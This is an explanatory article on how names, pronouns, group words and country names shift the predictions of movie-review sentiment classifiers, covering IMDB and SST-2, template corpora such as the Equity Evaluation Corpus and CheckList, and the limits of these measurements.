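# Demographic References in Movie Reviews and Their Effect on Predicted Sentiment

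## How movie-review sentiment is predicted and how a demographic shift is measured

A sentiment classifier is a program that decides whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Companies use classifiers on product reviews, survey answers and social media posts, and Microsoft and Google both sell sentiment classification as a service. Researchers have used movie reviews to develop these programs since the early 2000s, largely because film reviewers express strong opinions and attach ratings, which researchers can compare with the predictions.

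Film reviewers name actors, directors and characters, call them "he" or "she", and sometimes mention where they come from or what they believe. These details should not affect whether a classifier rates the review as favourable. To find out whether they do, researchers edit those words and run the classifier again. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021), for instance, takes a passage in which Jake walks into a mine shaft full of gas and changes "Jake" to "Julia", "his" to "her" and "He" to "She". If the prediction changes, the classifier has responded to something in the edit, but it is harder to establish whether it responded to gender or to something else that changed along with the name.

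### From a review to a score

A classifier with two labels boils a review down to one number, the logit, which can take any value. The more positive the logit, the more favourable the predicted sentiment. The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit $g(x)$ of a review $x$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \sigma(g(x)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(x)}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. Many models compute a separate number for each label and normalise them with softmax. With two labels this is equivalent, because the difference between the two numbers serves as the logit. People usually read the score as the probability that the review is positive, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that 80% of reviews with a score of 0.8 are positive.

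Converting a score to a label requires a threshold, usually 0.5. Reviews that score at or above it are labeled positive, and the rest negative. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, point out that the choice of threshold also affects bias tests, because the label changes only if the score crosses the threshold.

Because the sigmoid flattens toward 0 and 1, the same change in the logit moves a score near 0.5 more than one near either extreme. Suppose that swapping a name adds 0.2 to the logit. A review with a logit of 0 goes from a score of 0.50 to 0.55, while a review with a logit of 4 goes from 0.982 to 0.985, about one-fifteenth as far. A strongly positive or negative review can therefore hide an effect that would be visible in a lukewarm one. Prabhakaran and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toxicity model,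 which estimates how abusive an online comment is. The size of the score change after a name swap had a correlation of −0.48 with the comment's original score, so comments that already looked very toxic tended to move less.

Different kinds of classifier produce the logit in different ways. A fine-tuned classifier begins as a pretrained language model, such as BERT, which has learned general patterns of English from books and Wikipedia. A developer then trains it further on reviews with known labels, adjusting its weights so that it gives the correct label a higher probability. Jentzsch and Turan (2023) built their classifiers this way in *Gender Bias in BERT*, for an experiment that swapped gender words. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the same review gets the same score every time.

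A prompted model gets no such training. It receives the review with a plain-language request to name the sentiment, and it generates a reply. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models and prompted six, with some overlap. For the prompted models, they searched the generated text for the words "negative", "neutral" and "positive" and took the first match as the label. If there was no match, they picked one of the three labels at random. They also used random sampling to generate the replies, so the same prompt could produce different answers, and they ran each experiment five times to see how much the answers varied.

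This procedure yields a label but no score. Small shifts then remain invisible, and some of the label changes between two versions of a text would have happened if nobody had edited anything. (A researcher with access to the model's internals can get round this by reading off the probabilities of the words "positive" and "negative", which does give a score.)

### IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

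The usual source of reviews for this work is a collection that Andrew Maas and colleagues published in 2011, taken from the Internet Movie Database and commonly called IMDB. According to its documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, it has 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. On the site's 10-star scale, reviews with 4 stars or fewer count as negative and those with 7 or more as positive. The labelled set leaves out reviews with 5 or 6 stars. No film has more than 30 reviews or appears in both halves, so a classifier gains little by memorising words peculiar to one film. However, the same actor can appear in both halves, so a classifier can still apply in testing what it learned about that actor's name in training.

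The lack of 5- and 6-star reviews also matters for bias studies. The download page for Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* describes the reviews as "highly polar", which makes them a rather forgiving test. If most of the scores lie near 0 or 1, a name swap needs a strong effect to change the score noticeably, and a stronger one to change the label. The dataset excludes mixed reviews, where a small effect would matter most.

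Even so, researchers keep using the dataset because it has several advantages. The reviews often run to several paragraphs, and real people wrote them for their own reasons, so names and pronouns appear in natural contexts rather than in sentences an experimenter made up. Anyone can download them, presumably including the people who assemble training data for language models. The label comes from the reviewer's own star rating, so it can reflect the reviewer's attitude to actresses, for example, but not an annotator's.

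Star ratings apply to the film, not to the people in it. A positive review may call the villain a monster, and a negative one may praise the lead. If swapping a name changes the score, the predicted verdict on the film has changed, but this does not necessarily mean that the classifier rates the person differently.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank uses much shorter texts than the IMDB dataset and has outside judges label them. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took 10,662 review excerpts from the website Rotten Tomatoes and used a parser, a program that breaks sentences into their grammatical parts, to produce 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases. Three crowd workers rated each phrase, some as short as "nerdy folks", on a slider from very negative to very positive. The phrases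 appeared in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not influence the rating. The labels therefore record how readers interpreted the words, whereas IMDB labels record what the writer thought of the film. Readers found many of the sentences more or less neutral.

SST-2 is the version of the treebank with only two labels. It became a standard test as part of *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a suite of nine language tasks. *GLUE* lists 67,000 training items and 1,800 test items and describes the labels as sentence-level, but the treebank has far fewer than 67,000 sentences, so most of the training items must be phrases. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) distinguishes a training set of 6,920 whole sentences from one of 98,794 phrases, with the same 1,821 test sentences for both. Two classifiers "trained on SST-2" may therefore have learned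 from quite different material. It also seems unwise to compare a shift measured on one of these excerpts with one measured on an IMDB review, because a single name makes up a much larger share of an eight-word sentence than of a 300-word review.

Star ratings do not always match the text of a review. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that 2.9% of the labels in IMDB's test half are wrong. An algorithm picked out 1,310 reviews whose labels fitted badly with a model's predictions, and five crowd workers read each one. Fewer than three workers backed the original label for 725 of the reviews, which make up the 2.9%. "Wrong" is too strong a word for most of these, because only 173 had a majority for the opposite label. The workers reached no majority on the other 552, which suggests that the reviews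 were ambiguous or the workers were careless.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, doubted the workers' answers because some workers had spent implausibly little time on the text. They repeated the check on the same 1,310 reviews with stricter controls. Agreement among workers rose from 0.131 to 0.464, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of reviews whose label did not win a majority fell to 541, about 2.2% of the test half, and for 183 of those a majority chose the same replacement label. Workers judged only 105 reviews clearly mislabelled in both rounds. One of the mislabelled reviews printed in the paper contains the words "Definitely would recommend" but has a negative label.

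So the share of plainly wrong labels is probably nearer 1% than 3%, though both counts leave out any errors the algorithm failed to flag. Nobody seems to have recounted IMDB's errors since. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of seven newer benchmarks of other kinds, describes similar neglect, with labels that nobody revisits after release and errors that pass from one benchmark into the next.

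This level of label error is tolerable for measuring a demographic shift, because the measurement compares one prediction with another and does not use the labels. Wrong labels do more harm in studies that compare error rates between groups, since a prediction counts as an error when it disagrees with the label.

### The person in the review and the person who wrote it

A gendered word in a review can refer to different people. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to, and the speaker. A movie review usually addresses the general public, so a gendered word in it usually refers either to someone who appears in or worked on the film or to the reviewer.

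The gender of a text's author and the gender of the person spoken about are different signals. Dinan and colleagues trained a model to recognise the author's gender, and it was right 78% of the time. On the gender of the person spoken about, the same model was right 47% of the time. Women may choose different words from men when they write reviews, whoever stars in the film, so a classifier could treat the two groups' reviews differently even if names had no effect on its predictions.

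Most of the evidence from movie reviews concerns the person written about rather than the reviewer, and Jentzsch and Turan say explicitly that this is what they measure. The reason is partly practical, since changing "he" to "she" takes only a word list, whereas rewriting a review as though a different person had written it means changing much more. But swapping every gendered word in a review also turns "my wife and I loved it" into "my husband and I loved it", which changes what the reader infers about the reviewer. Asyrofi and colleagues explain demographic bias with the change from "I am an Asian man" to "I am a black woman", which is wholly about the author, although their film example is about a character.

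### What should stay the same

These tests are based on the idea of fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017). *Counterfactual Fairness* defines a decision as fair towards a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. The characteristic that should make no difference, such as gender, race, religion or national origin, is called the protected attribute.

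Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned this into something one can test on text. Take a text $x$, replace a word that signals a group with the corresponding word for another group, and call the result $x'$. The classifier passes if, for every text and every such replacement,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the tester is willing to accept. Their own toxicity model failed badly: "Some people are gay" scored 98% and "Some people are straight" 2%. Asyrofi and colleagues ask for something different, namely that both versions get the same label. A classifier can meet that demand while its scores wander about on one side of the threshold, and can break it with a tiny shift across 0.5.

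This test is much narrower than the original idea, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, because it changes the words in a review and not the people it describes. If a woman had played the lead, the film might have been different, and the reviewer might have written something else. The edited review ignores these possibilities and keeps the context fixed, so the test isolates how the classifier treats a word in that context.

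Some pairs that differ only in a demographic term should receive different scores. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a familiar insult. In a movie review, "They cast a man as Joan of Arc" is probably a remark on an odd decision, while "They cast a woman as Joan of Arc" describes the expected choice. A classifier that scores these two sentences differently may be correct. A classifier can also pass the test without being any good, since one that returned 0.5 for every review would pass perfectly.

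### Three ways to measure a shift

Call a name, pronoun, nationality or group word that signals someone's group an identity mention. Two versions of a text that differ only in an identity mention form a counterfactual pair. Say there are $N$ pairs, and that $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two versions in pair $i$. The sentiment shift for that pair is

$$\Delta_i = f(b_i) - f(a_i)$$

and there are three common ways to sum up the shifts. In the last one, $y$ is the label after thresholding and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

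$$\text{mean signed shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i$$

$$\text{mean absolute shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y(a_i) \neq y(b_i)]$$

Jentzsch and Turan report both means, with the female version as $a$ and the male version as $b$, so a positive signed mean indicates higher scores for men. Other researchers subtract in the opposite order, so readers need to check the order before comparing signs.

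Here is an invented example with four pairs, which uses the same convention and a threshold of 0.5.

| Invented review line | Score with "Anna" | Score with "Adam" | Shift | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "___ carries the film, and I would happily see it again." | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 | positive, positive |
| "___ does what the script allows, which isn't much, but I stayed to the end." | 0.46 | 0.56 | +0.10 | negative, positive |
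| "Slow in places, though ___ is worth the ticket." | 0.62 | 0.53 | −0.09 | positive, positive |
| "Not even ___ could rescue this mess." | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 | negative, negative |

The shifts add up to +0.01, so the mean signed shift is 0.0025. Their absolute values add up to 0.23, so the mean absolute shift is 0.0575. The label changes in one of the four pairs, a flip rate of 25%. The signed mean is close to zero because the shifts between Anna and Adam have no consistent direction across these four lines. Individual reviews still move by up to a tenth of the scale, so the signed mean alone would wrongly suggest that the name makes no difference to this classifier.

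The second and third lines shift by almost the same amount, but only the second changes its label, because its scores fall on either side of 0.5. The first line's score barely changes, even though its logit falls by 0.53 while the second line's rises by only 0.40, because the first review is so favourable that the sigmoid flattens the change.

The percentage of changed labels depends on which texts are counted. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a measure that leaves out texts labeled negative in both versions. In the example, this excludes the fourth line, so the one changed label is one in three instead of one in four.

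The mean absolute shift also has a weakness. Any edit is likely to change the score slightly, and because absolute values are never negative, these small changes raise the mean instead of cancelling out. Estimating how much of the shift comes from the names Anna and Adam therefore requires a control edit, which is a replacement that changes neither the sentiment nor anyone's identity, such as replacing "film" with "movie". A mean absolute shift of 0.0575 would be worrying if the control edit moved the score by 0.005 on average in the same four lines, but much less so if it moved the score by 0.05.

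## Short test sentences with a blank for a name, group or country

The four invented review lines with a blank for Anna or Adam are templates, sentences that a researcher fills with one identity mention after another. Much of the early evidence that demographic references shift predicted sentiment comes from far shorter templates, often four or five words long. These short templates are easy to write, but they look little like movie reviews, and most contain no opinion about a film.

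### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built the best-known set of such test sentences, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. It has 8,640 English sentences made from 11 templates. Seven templates contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, such as "I saw ___ in the market". Sixty expressions can fill the blank. Forty are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men, such as Latisha, Jamel, Katie and Roger. The other twenty form pairs such as "my sister" and "my brother". Each emotional template takes twenty emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. It therefore produces 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences, while a neutral template produces 60.

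The corpus was used to test 219 systems that fifty teams had submitted to a competition. The systems predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a tweet expressed anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (positive sentiment). The organisers gave the teams the corpus as a second test set without saying where it came from, and revealed its purpose only after the competition, so nobody could tune a system to pass.

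For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the scores for paired phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad", and the average scores for the female and male names. For race, they compared the average scores for the two sets of twenty names. They tested whether each system consistently scored one group higher, using a strict significance threshold because they ran 438 such tests.

| What the systems predicted | Systems | Gender: no significant difference | Women higher | Men higher | Race: no significant difference | African American names higher | European American names higher |
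|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Valence is the closest of the five to a movie-review label, and most systems gave higher valence scores to sentences about women and to sentences with European American names. The race results are consistent across the table. African American names raised predicted anger, fear and sadness and lowered predicted joy.

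The differences were consistent but small. In the systems with a significant lean, the average difference was at most 0.03, although one system's scores differed by 0.34 on a single pair. The race differences were smaller still. In the 29 systems that favoured European American names on valence, the African American version scored about 0.011 lower in the pairs where it scored lower. This is probably partly because averaging over twenty names reduces the effect of any one name, whereas "my mom" and "my dad" are compared as single phrases. The same averaging would also make a small lean easier to detect, so it seems unwise to conclude from the table that race bias was more widespread than gender bias.

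A system could show no significant gender difference partly because its scores were noisy. On anger, the scores of the 12 systems with no significant difference changed by about 0.04 per sentence pair, roughly twice as much as those of the other systems. The changes went in both directions, so they averaged close to zero. Most systems with no significant difference also did badly at the competition's task.

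Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace the leanings to a cause because they knew little about how the teams had built their systems. Their own simple baseline learned only from the individual words in the competition's tweets. Its scores shifted with gender, so some of the gender association must have been in the tweets. Its race differences varied by less than 0.002, presumably because names like Latisha rarely appear in the tweets. The larger race shifts in other systems probably came from material the teams had added, such as pretrained word representations.

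*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, calls the corpus a "bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror" and notes that exactly half the sentences are male and half female, by design. The corpus can show that a word in the blank changes the score, but its proportions don't match those of any real collection of text.

### The same sentences on an IMDB-trained classifier

The competition systems were trained on tweets. A blog post titled *huggingface sentiment* repeated the test on five publicly available classifiers, one of them fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. It used the 5,600 emotional sentences with first names and counted how often each model gave each label.

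The IMDB model gives positive labels to about 72% of sentences with African American names and 67% of those with European American names. Male and female names differ by little more than one percentage point. Most of the competition's valence systems show the opposite race difference. In a larger model from the same post, based on RoBERTa (a refined version of BERT), the race difference nearly disappears and changes direction, with 36.6% positive labels for African American names and 37.6% for European American names.

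These percentages also show that the sentences suit the IMDB model badly. It correctly labelled every joy sentence positive, but it also labelled 74% of the fear sentences and 67% of the sadness sentences positive. This may be because thrillers are meant to terrify their audience, and film reviewers often use "heartbreaking" as praise. A classifier trained on such reviews will have low confidence in its label for "Ellen feels miserable", and when a sentence scores near the threshold, changing the name can easily change the label.

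The wording around the name mattered as well. With the five sadness words in "___ feels ___", the model gave a positive label to 54 of 100 sentences with African American names and 35 of 100 with European American names. In "___ made me feel ___", with the same names and the same emotion words, the counts were 61 and 55. The gap shrank from 19 points to 6 although nobody had touched the names. (Ten names per cell is also a thin basis for a claim about race, because a first name carries more than a demographic group.)

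The post concluded that the differences "don't seem staggering" but should be zero. Its author was more annoyed that none of the models' description pages, known as model cards, mentioned any risk of bias.

### Group words in place of names

A template can also state the group directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method inspired by software testing that checks a language model with many small tests, each aimed at one ability. Its fairness tests used the template "I am a ___ ___", filled with a group word and a noun, as in "I am a black woman". These sentences describe the writer rather than somebody in a film.

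They tried it on the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon as of late 2019, and on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the film-review excerpts in SST-2. The commercial services correctly labelled all these sentences neutral. The BERT model always predicted negative when the group word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive for words such as "Asian" and "straight".

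This appears to be the clearest demographic pattern in any of the template studies, because the label depends entirely on the group word. However, the BERT model often misclassified neutral sentences of every kind. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a score between one third and two thirds as neutral, and by that standard BERT failed on 94.6% of short neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft". RoBERTa failed on 81.8%. A strong score for "I am a gay man" is therefore unsurprising in these models. The consistent direction for each group still needs explaining, because a model with no relevant associations would not be expected to put "gay" on one side and "straight" on the other.

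CheckList also tested two film-review models, BERT and RoBERTa, by swapping names and places in real tweets about airlines. A swap counted as a failure if the label changed and the score moved by more than 0.1. Changing a person's name caused failures in 6.6% of cases for BERT and 2.4% for RoBERTa, and changing a location did so in 7.6% and 6.4%. Replacing neutral words with other neutral words caused failures in 10.2% of cases for both models. Swapping two adjacent letters caused failures about as often as changing a name, in 5.2% of cases for BERT and 3.8% for RoBERTa.

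Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, studied groups that American studies leave out. They tested DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2. This was then the default sentiment model in software from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing such models. They took sentences containing a group word from Indian English-language news and magazines, rather than writing templates, and replaced that word with others of the same type. For example, "Gujarati people love food" becomes "Kashmiri people love food". They used 357 sentences for regions, 1,050 for caste and 1,200 for religion. Where enough sentences existed, they drew an equal number for each word so that the subject matter associated with one group would not distort the comparison.

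The terms for Mizoram and Telangana lowered scores the most of any region, while those for Rajasthan and Gujarat were among the terms that raised scores most. "Dalit" and "OBC" (Other Backward Classes, an official category), which both refer to historically marginalised groups, lowered scores. "Muslim" and "Hindu" also lowered scores, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised them. Hindus are the large majority in India, so the results for religion do not match which groups are disadvantaged there. The model may have learned how often English text mentions each religion in connection with conflict, but Bhatt and colleagues did not test this.

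Using existing sentences removes one worry about templates, that the result depends on a single wording. But news sentences often express no sentiment, and this DistilBERT model can only label them "positive" or "negative".

### "This film was filmed in" France or Afghanistan

The most widely discussed example comes from the same model. Its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, warns of biased predictions and gives the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY". The probability of a positive label is 0.89 with France in the blank and 0.08 with Afghanistan. The model still has an accuracy of 91.3% on SST-2's development set. The card also refers to a world map on which Aurélien Géron, a machine-learning author, plotted the score for every country.

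The shift of 0.81 is much larger than the averages of 0.03 or less in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, but the figures are hardly comparable. Hugging Face chose a striking pair of countries, while Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged over a whole corpus. The competition systems also learned to predict graded scores, so a neutral sentence could score in the middle of the scale. DistilBERT learned from examples labeled either positive or negative, which favors scores away from 0.5.

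Analytics India Magazine's *Why does DistilBERT love movies filmed in India, not Iraq?* reports an exchange about the map. Nils Reimers, a researcher at Hugging Face, blamed the model's design, because the sentence is neutral but the model has no neutral class and so "has to predict some sentiment". Géron replied that the cause was a strong bias from pretraining, unrelated to films. Géron's evidence was that Germany was one of the few Western European countries with a negative score, which Géron attributed to the Second World War.

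A forced choice between positive and negative explains why a sentence that expresses no opinion can get an extreme score, but not why France and Afghanistan get opposite scores. A classifier that had learned nothing about the two countries could have given both the same score, whether 0.5 or 0.89. The difference must come from associations that the model picked up in pretraining or fine-tuning. Géron's guess about pretraining is plausible, but reviews of war documentaries could also have taught the model to associate "Afghanistan" with bad news, and nobody seems to have separated the two sources.

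The model reacts just as strongly to words that have nothing to do with any protected attribute. *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports scores for plain sentences about food and shopping, and readers added their own examples. A sentence about Indian food scored 0.863, while sentences about Cantonese, Polish and Tunisian food all scored over 96% negative, and one about barbecue scored 98% negative. One reader found that the model rated wanting to buy a car as negative and having bought one as positive. "Let's go eat babies" got a positive score of 0.972. The linguist Mark Liberman observed that sentiment analysis is supposed to recover the feeling a writer intended, and that scores like these reveal very little about the writers' attitudes.

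It helps to put the two country scores back on the logit scale:

$$\ln\frac{0.89}{0.11} \approx 2.09 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.08}{0.92} \approx -2.44$$

The difference is about 4.5 logits, so changing the country multiplies the odds of a positive label by roughly 93. Suppose the reviewer then gives an opinion of the film, and that the opinion adds the same amount to the logit whatever the country. An opinion that adds 5 logits would by itself raise a score of 0.5 to 0.993.

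| Opinion added, in logits | Score with France | Score with Afghanistan | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.89 | 0.08 | positive, negative |
| +2 | 0.98 | 0.39 | positive, negative |
| +5 | 0.999 | 0.93 | positive, positive |
| −5 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | negative, negative |

With a strong opinion in the text, the gap of 0.81 shrinks to about 0.07 and the label no longer depends on the country. On these assumptions, the labels differ only if the opinion is worth between −2.1 and +2.4 logits, so the country would change the label only in lukewarm reviews. Real networks don't simply add effects, so the country might matter less beside words like "superb", or more if the review dwells on it. Still, the calculation shows why the scores of 0.89 and 0.08 are a poor guide to what would happen in a full review. The harm would be in texts without a clear opinion, which people also run through sentiment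 classifiers. Language Log found that users had downloaded this model about 3.7 million times in the preceding month, and Géron suspected that financial analysts were applying it to news without correcting for the country.

### The same sentence in Malay

If DistilBERT's ranking of countries reflected how the world's text treats those countries, other models should rank them similarly. A Malay version of the test offers a rough check. Malaya, a software library for the Malay language, has a documentation page called *Sentiment bias towards countries* that gives the results of running "movie ni dirakam di ___" ("this movie was recorded in ___") through its sentiment model for 255 countries and territories. There are versions of the page for two releases of the library, which use different models, and both models have a neutral label as well as positive and negative. The table shows the probability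 of the positive label for some of the places, with the earlier model's figures taken from the older page.

| Place | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| Afghanistan | 0.0002 | 0.17 |
| Kenya | 0.999 | 0.21 |
| Croatia | 0.997 | 0.06 |
| Bangladesh | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Nepal | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Republic of Congo | 0.0008 | 0.99 |
| Bhutan | 0.0003 | 0.97 |
| South Korea | 0.0003 | 0.86 |
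| Malaysia | 0.016 | 0.009 |

Kenya and Croatia have some of the highest scores in the older release and unremarkable ones in the newer release, while the Republic of Congo and Bhutan rise from near 0 to near 1. Ten places score above 0.5 in the older release and 27 in the newer one. Only Nepal and the Siachen Glacier, a disputed area in the Karakoram, are on both lists. France and Afghanistan score about the same in the older release, but Afghanistan scores higher in the newer one.

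Differences between languages could explain some of the disagreement with DistilBERT. Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, filled matching templates in English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian and Hebrew, and found that the favoured groups usually varied with the language. In English, one model labelled "As a Black woman, she feels hopeless" positive and the same sentence about an Asian woman negative, while in Chinese the two labels were reversed. The models also showed some tendency to favour the groups that dominate each language's culture. Malaya's models do not show this tendency, as Malaysia scores close to zero in both. Language also cannot explain why two models for Malay disagree with each other.

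Because the test sentences contain so little information, small accidents of training probably determine much of the ranking. If so, an extreme score for one country in one model is weak evidence about how sentiment models in general treat that country. It is still a real defect for anyone who uses that model, whatever its cause.

The Malay results also count against a simple version of Reimers's explanation. These models had a neutral label but often didn't predict it. For a film recorded in Malaysia, both releases gave "negative" a probability above 0.90. For a film recorded in Israel, the older release gave "neutral" 0.90, while the newer one gave "negative" 0.86. Adding a third label helps only if the model learns from its training data to apply it to sentences like these.

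### Rewording the sentence

The IMDB model's gap was 19 points in one template and 6 in another, which raises the question of how much template results depend on phrasing. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested this in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. They wrote 40 rewordings of the seven emotional templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, meant to keep the content the same. For example, "The situation makes ___ feel sad" became "___ is feeling sad due to the situation". Some rewordings only replaced the full stop with an exclamation mark. A small group of language-technology experts reviewed the list, and the researchers kept the rewordings that a majority approved.

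They then fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on the competition's valence tweets and tested each template for a significant gender difference. Men received higher scores on six of the seven original templates, and the other showed no significant difference. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. In nine of these, a male advantage was no longer significant; in three, a male advantage appeared where the original had none; and in one, the advantage switched from men to women.

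So a researcher who had worded the sentences differently would have had about a one-in-three chance of reporting a different result for a given template. That is uncomfortable, but milder than the extremes the paper leads with, such as an 81% fall in one bias measure and a 162% rise in another. Those come from other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and guessing a missing word. In sentiment analysis, the direction of the difference mostly stayed the same. Men had a significant advantage in 28 of the 40 rewordings and women in one. A difference that lost significance may also have changed very little in size.

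Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. "___ feels sad" describes a person's mood, while "___ is dealing with a depressing situation" describes circumstances, and a reader could reasonably find one gloomier than the other. Relying on a single template is still unreliable, because the person's gender should make no difference in either sentence. But not all of the 13 changed conclusions are due to trivial edits.

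The direction of the gender difference is another reason for caution, because it evidently does not carry over from one model to the next. This model gave men higher scores in most templates, whereas 22 of the 36 valence systems in the competition gave women higher scores on the same corpus after training on the same kind of tweets.

### Groups that writers rarely name

Templates can also cause problems by naming a group that people usually leave unstated. American writers often refer to a "Black president" but seldom to a "White president", because readers assume the majority group by default. Linguists use the term markedness for this habit of labeling the unusual case but not the default. A template that inserts "White" therefore produces a phrase that may be rarer in a model's training text than the same phrase with "Black".

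Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, a forerunner of their 2026 paper on template-based probes, found what such an effect might look like. They fine-tuned language models on the film-review sentences of the Stanford treebank, with the five grades merged into negative, neutral and positive. Then they filled three sets of templates with words for six racial or ethnic groups. One set included lines such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage". Another described occupations, as in "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". For each group $g$ they calculated how often the model labelled a positive or neutral text negative, and subtracted the average over all groups:

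$$d(g) = \mathrm{FPR}(g) - \overline{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

FPR stands for false positive rate, where a "positive" is a negative sentiment label. A value above zero means that harmless text about the group is labeled negative unusually often.

In the templates with lines about heritage and culture, most models had a value significantly above zero for "White". Several also had smaller elevated values for African American and Asian groups. In the occupation sentences, every model was less likely to mislabel the text as positive when the cartoonist was White. Four prompted models showed similar gaps for both White and African American text, though with more noise, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the pattern.

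Taken literally, this would mean that the models were prejudiced against White people, but Kohankhaki and colleagues think the templates are a more likely cause. They hypothesize that the models make errors because "a White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase. But "a Pacific Islander cartoonist" must be rare as well, and the models did not treat that group in the same way. Rarity alone also doesn't explain why the predicted label would be negative. Another possibility is that writers who use the word "White" for people are often writing about racism or conflict. In that case, the association between the word and negative text is real, even if it has little to do with cartoonists. A comparison with the bare sentence, "A cartoonist is a person who ...", would help, because it shows what the model predicts for the phrasing people normally use.

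Whatever the cause, the finding undermines the usual assumption that a model disfavours the group that scores lower in a template test. The gap between groups may have shrunk in later models. Kohankhaki and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of false negative labels, averaged over the three template sets. It was 0.207 for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and 0.020 for the later Llama 3 with 8 billion. The improvement was less clear for false positive labels, where the difference was 0.143 for the Llama 2 model, 0.089 for Llama 3 and 0.141 for Mistral 7B, which is also newer.

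All of these models are old by 2026 standards. There is little newer work on film-review classifiers and short test material. Zuiran (2025), in *Cross Dataset Fairness Evaluation of Transformer Based Sentiment Models*, evaluated RoBERTa and MentalBERT, a BERT variant for text about mental health, after fine-tuning on SST-2. Their performance differed by gender and race on a separate dataset with demographic annotations. There appears to be no published test of the country sentence on the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

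### Templates as a cheap screen

Despite these problems, templates are worth keeping because they are quick and easy to use. Anyone can type the France and Afghanistan sentences into a web page and see within a minute that a popular model has a problem. The tester needs no labelled data or access to the model's internals, and everyone can agree in advance on the right answer for a sentence like "I am a black woman".

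Ribeiro and colleagues collected some evidence that the approach works in practice. Microsoft's sentiment team had already tested its product extensively, but it found many new bugs in a session of about five hours with CheckList. In another experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked without help wrote about 7 cases per test and found 2.2 serious bugs each. Those who had CheckList's list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had its templates found 6.2 and wrote 198 cases per test. Most of the benefit therefore came from the list, while the templates mainly increased the number of cases.

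Passing a template test is much less informative than failing one, which is a reason to examine the model more closely. Google's service labelled every "I am a ___ ___" sentence neutral but failed on 15.1% of the name swaps in airline tweets. Ribeiro and colleagues say that passing shows only that a model is "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

A few easy additions make a screen more informative. Using several wordings of each template shows whether a difference survives rephrasing. A version with no group word provides a baseline for groups that usually go unnamed. Words with no demographic meaning, like Language Log's barbecue, can serve as control edits. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises counterfactual tests in general for tacitly attributing every difference to the demographic word, and proposes baselines of this kind. Rephrased templates still lack the surrounding review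 and its verdict on the film. To include these, researchers either edit full reviews or generate templates automatically from them, which leaves the blank among a real reviewer's opinions.

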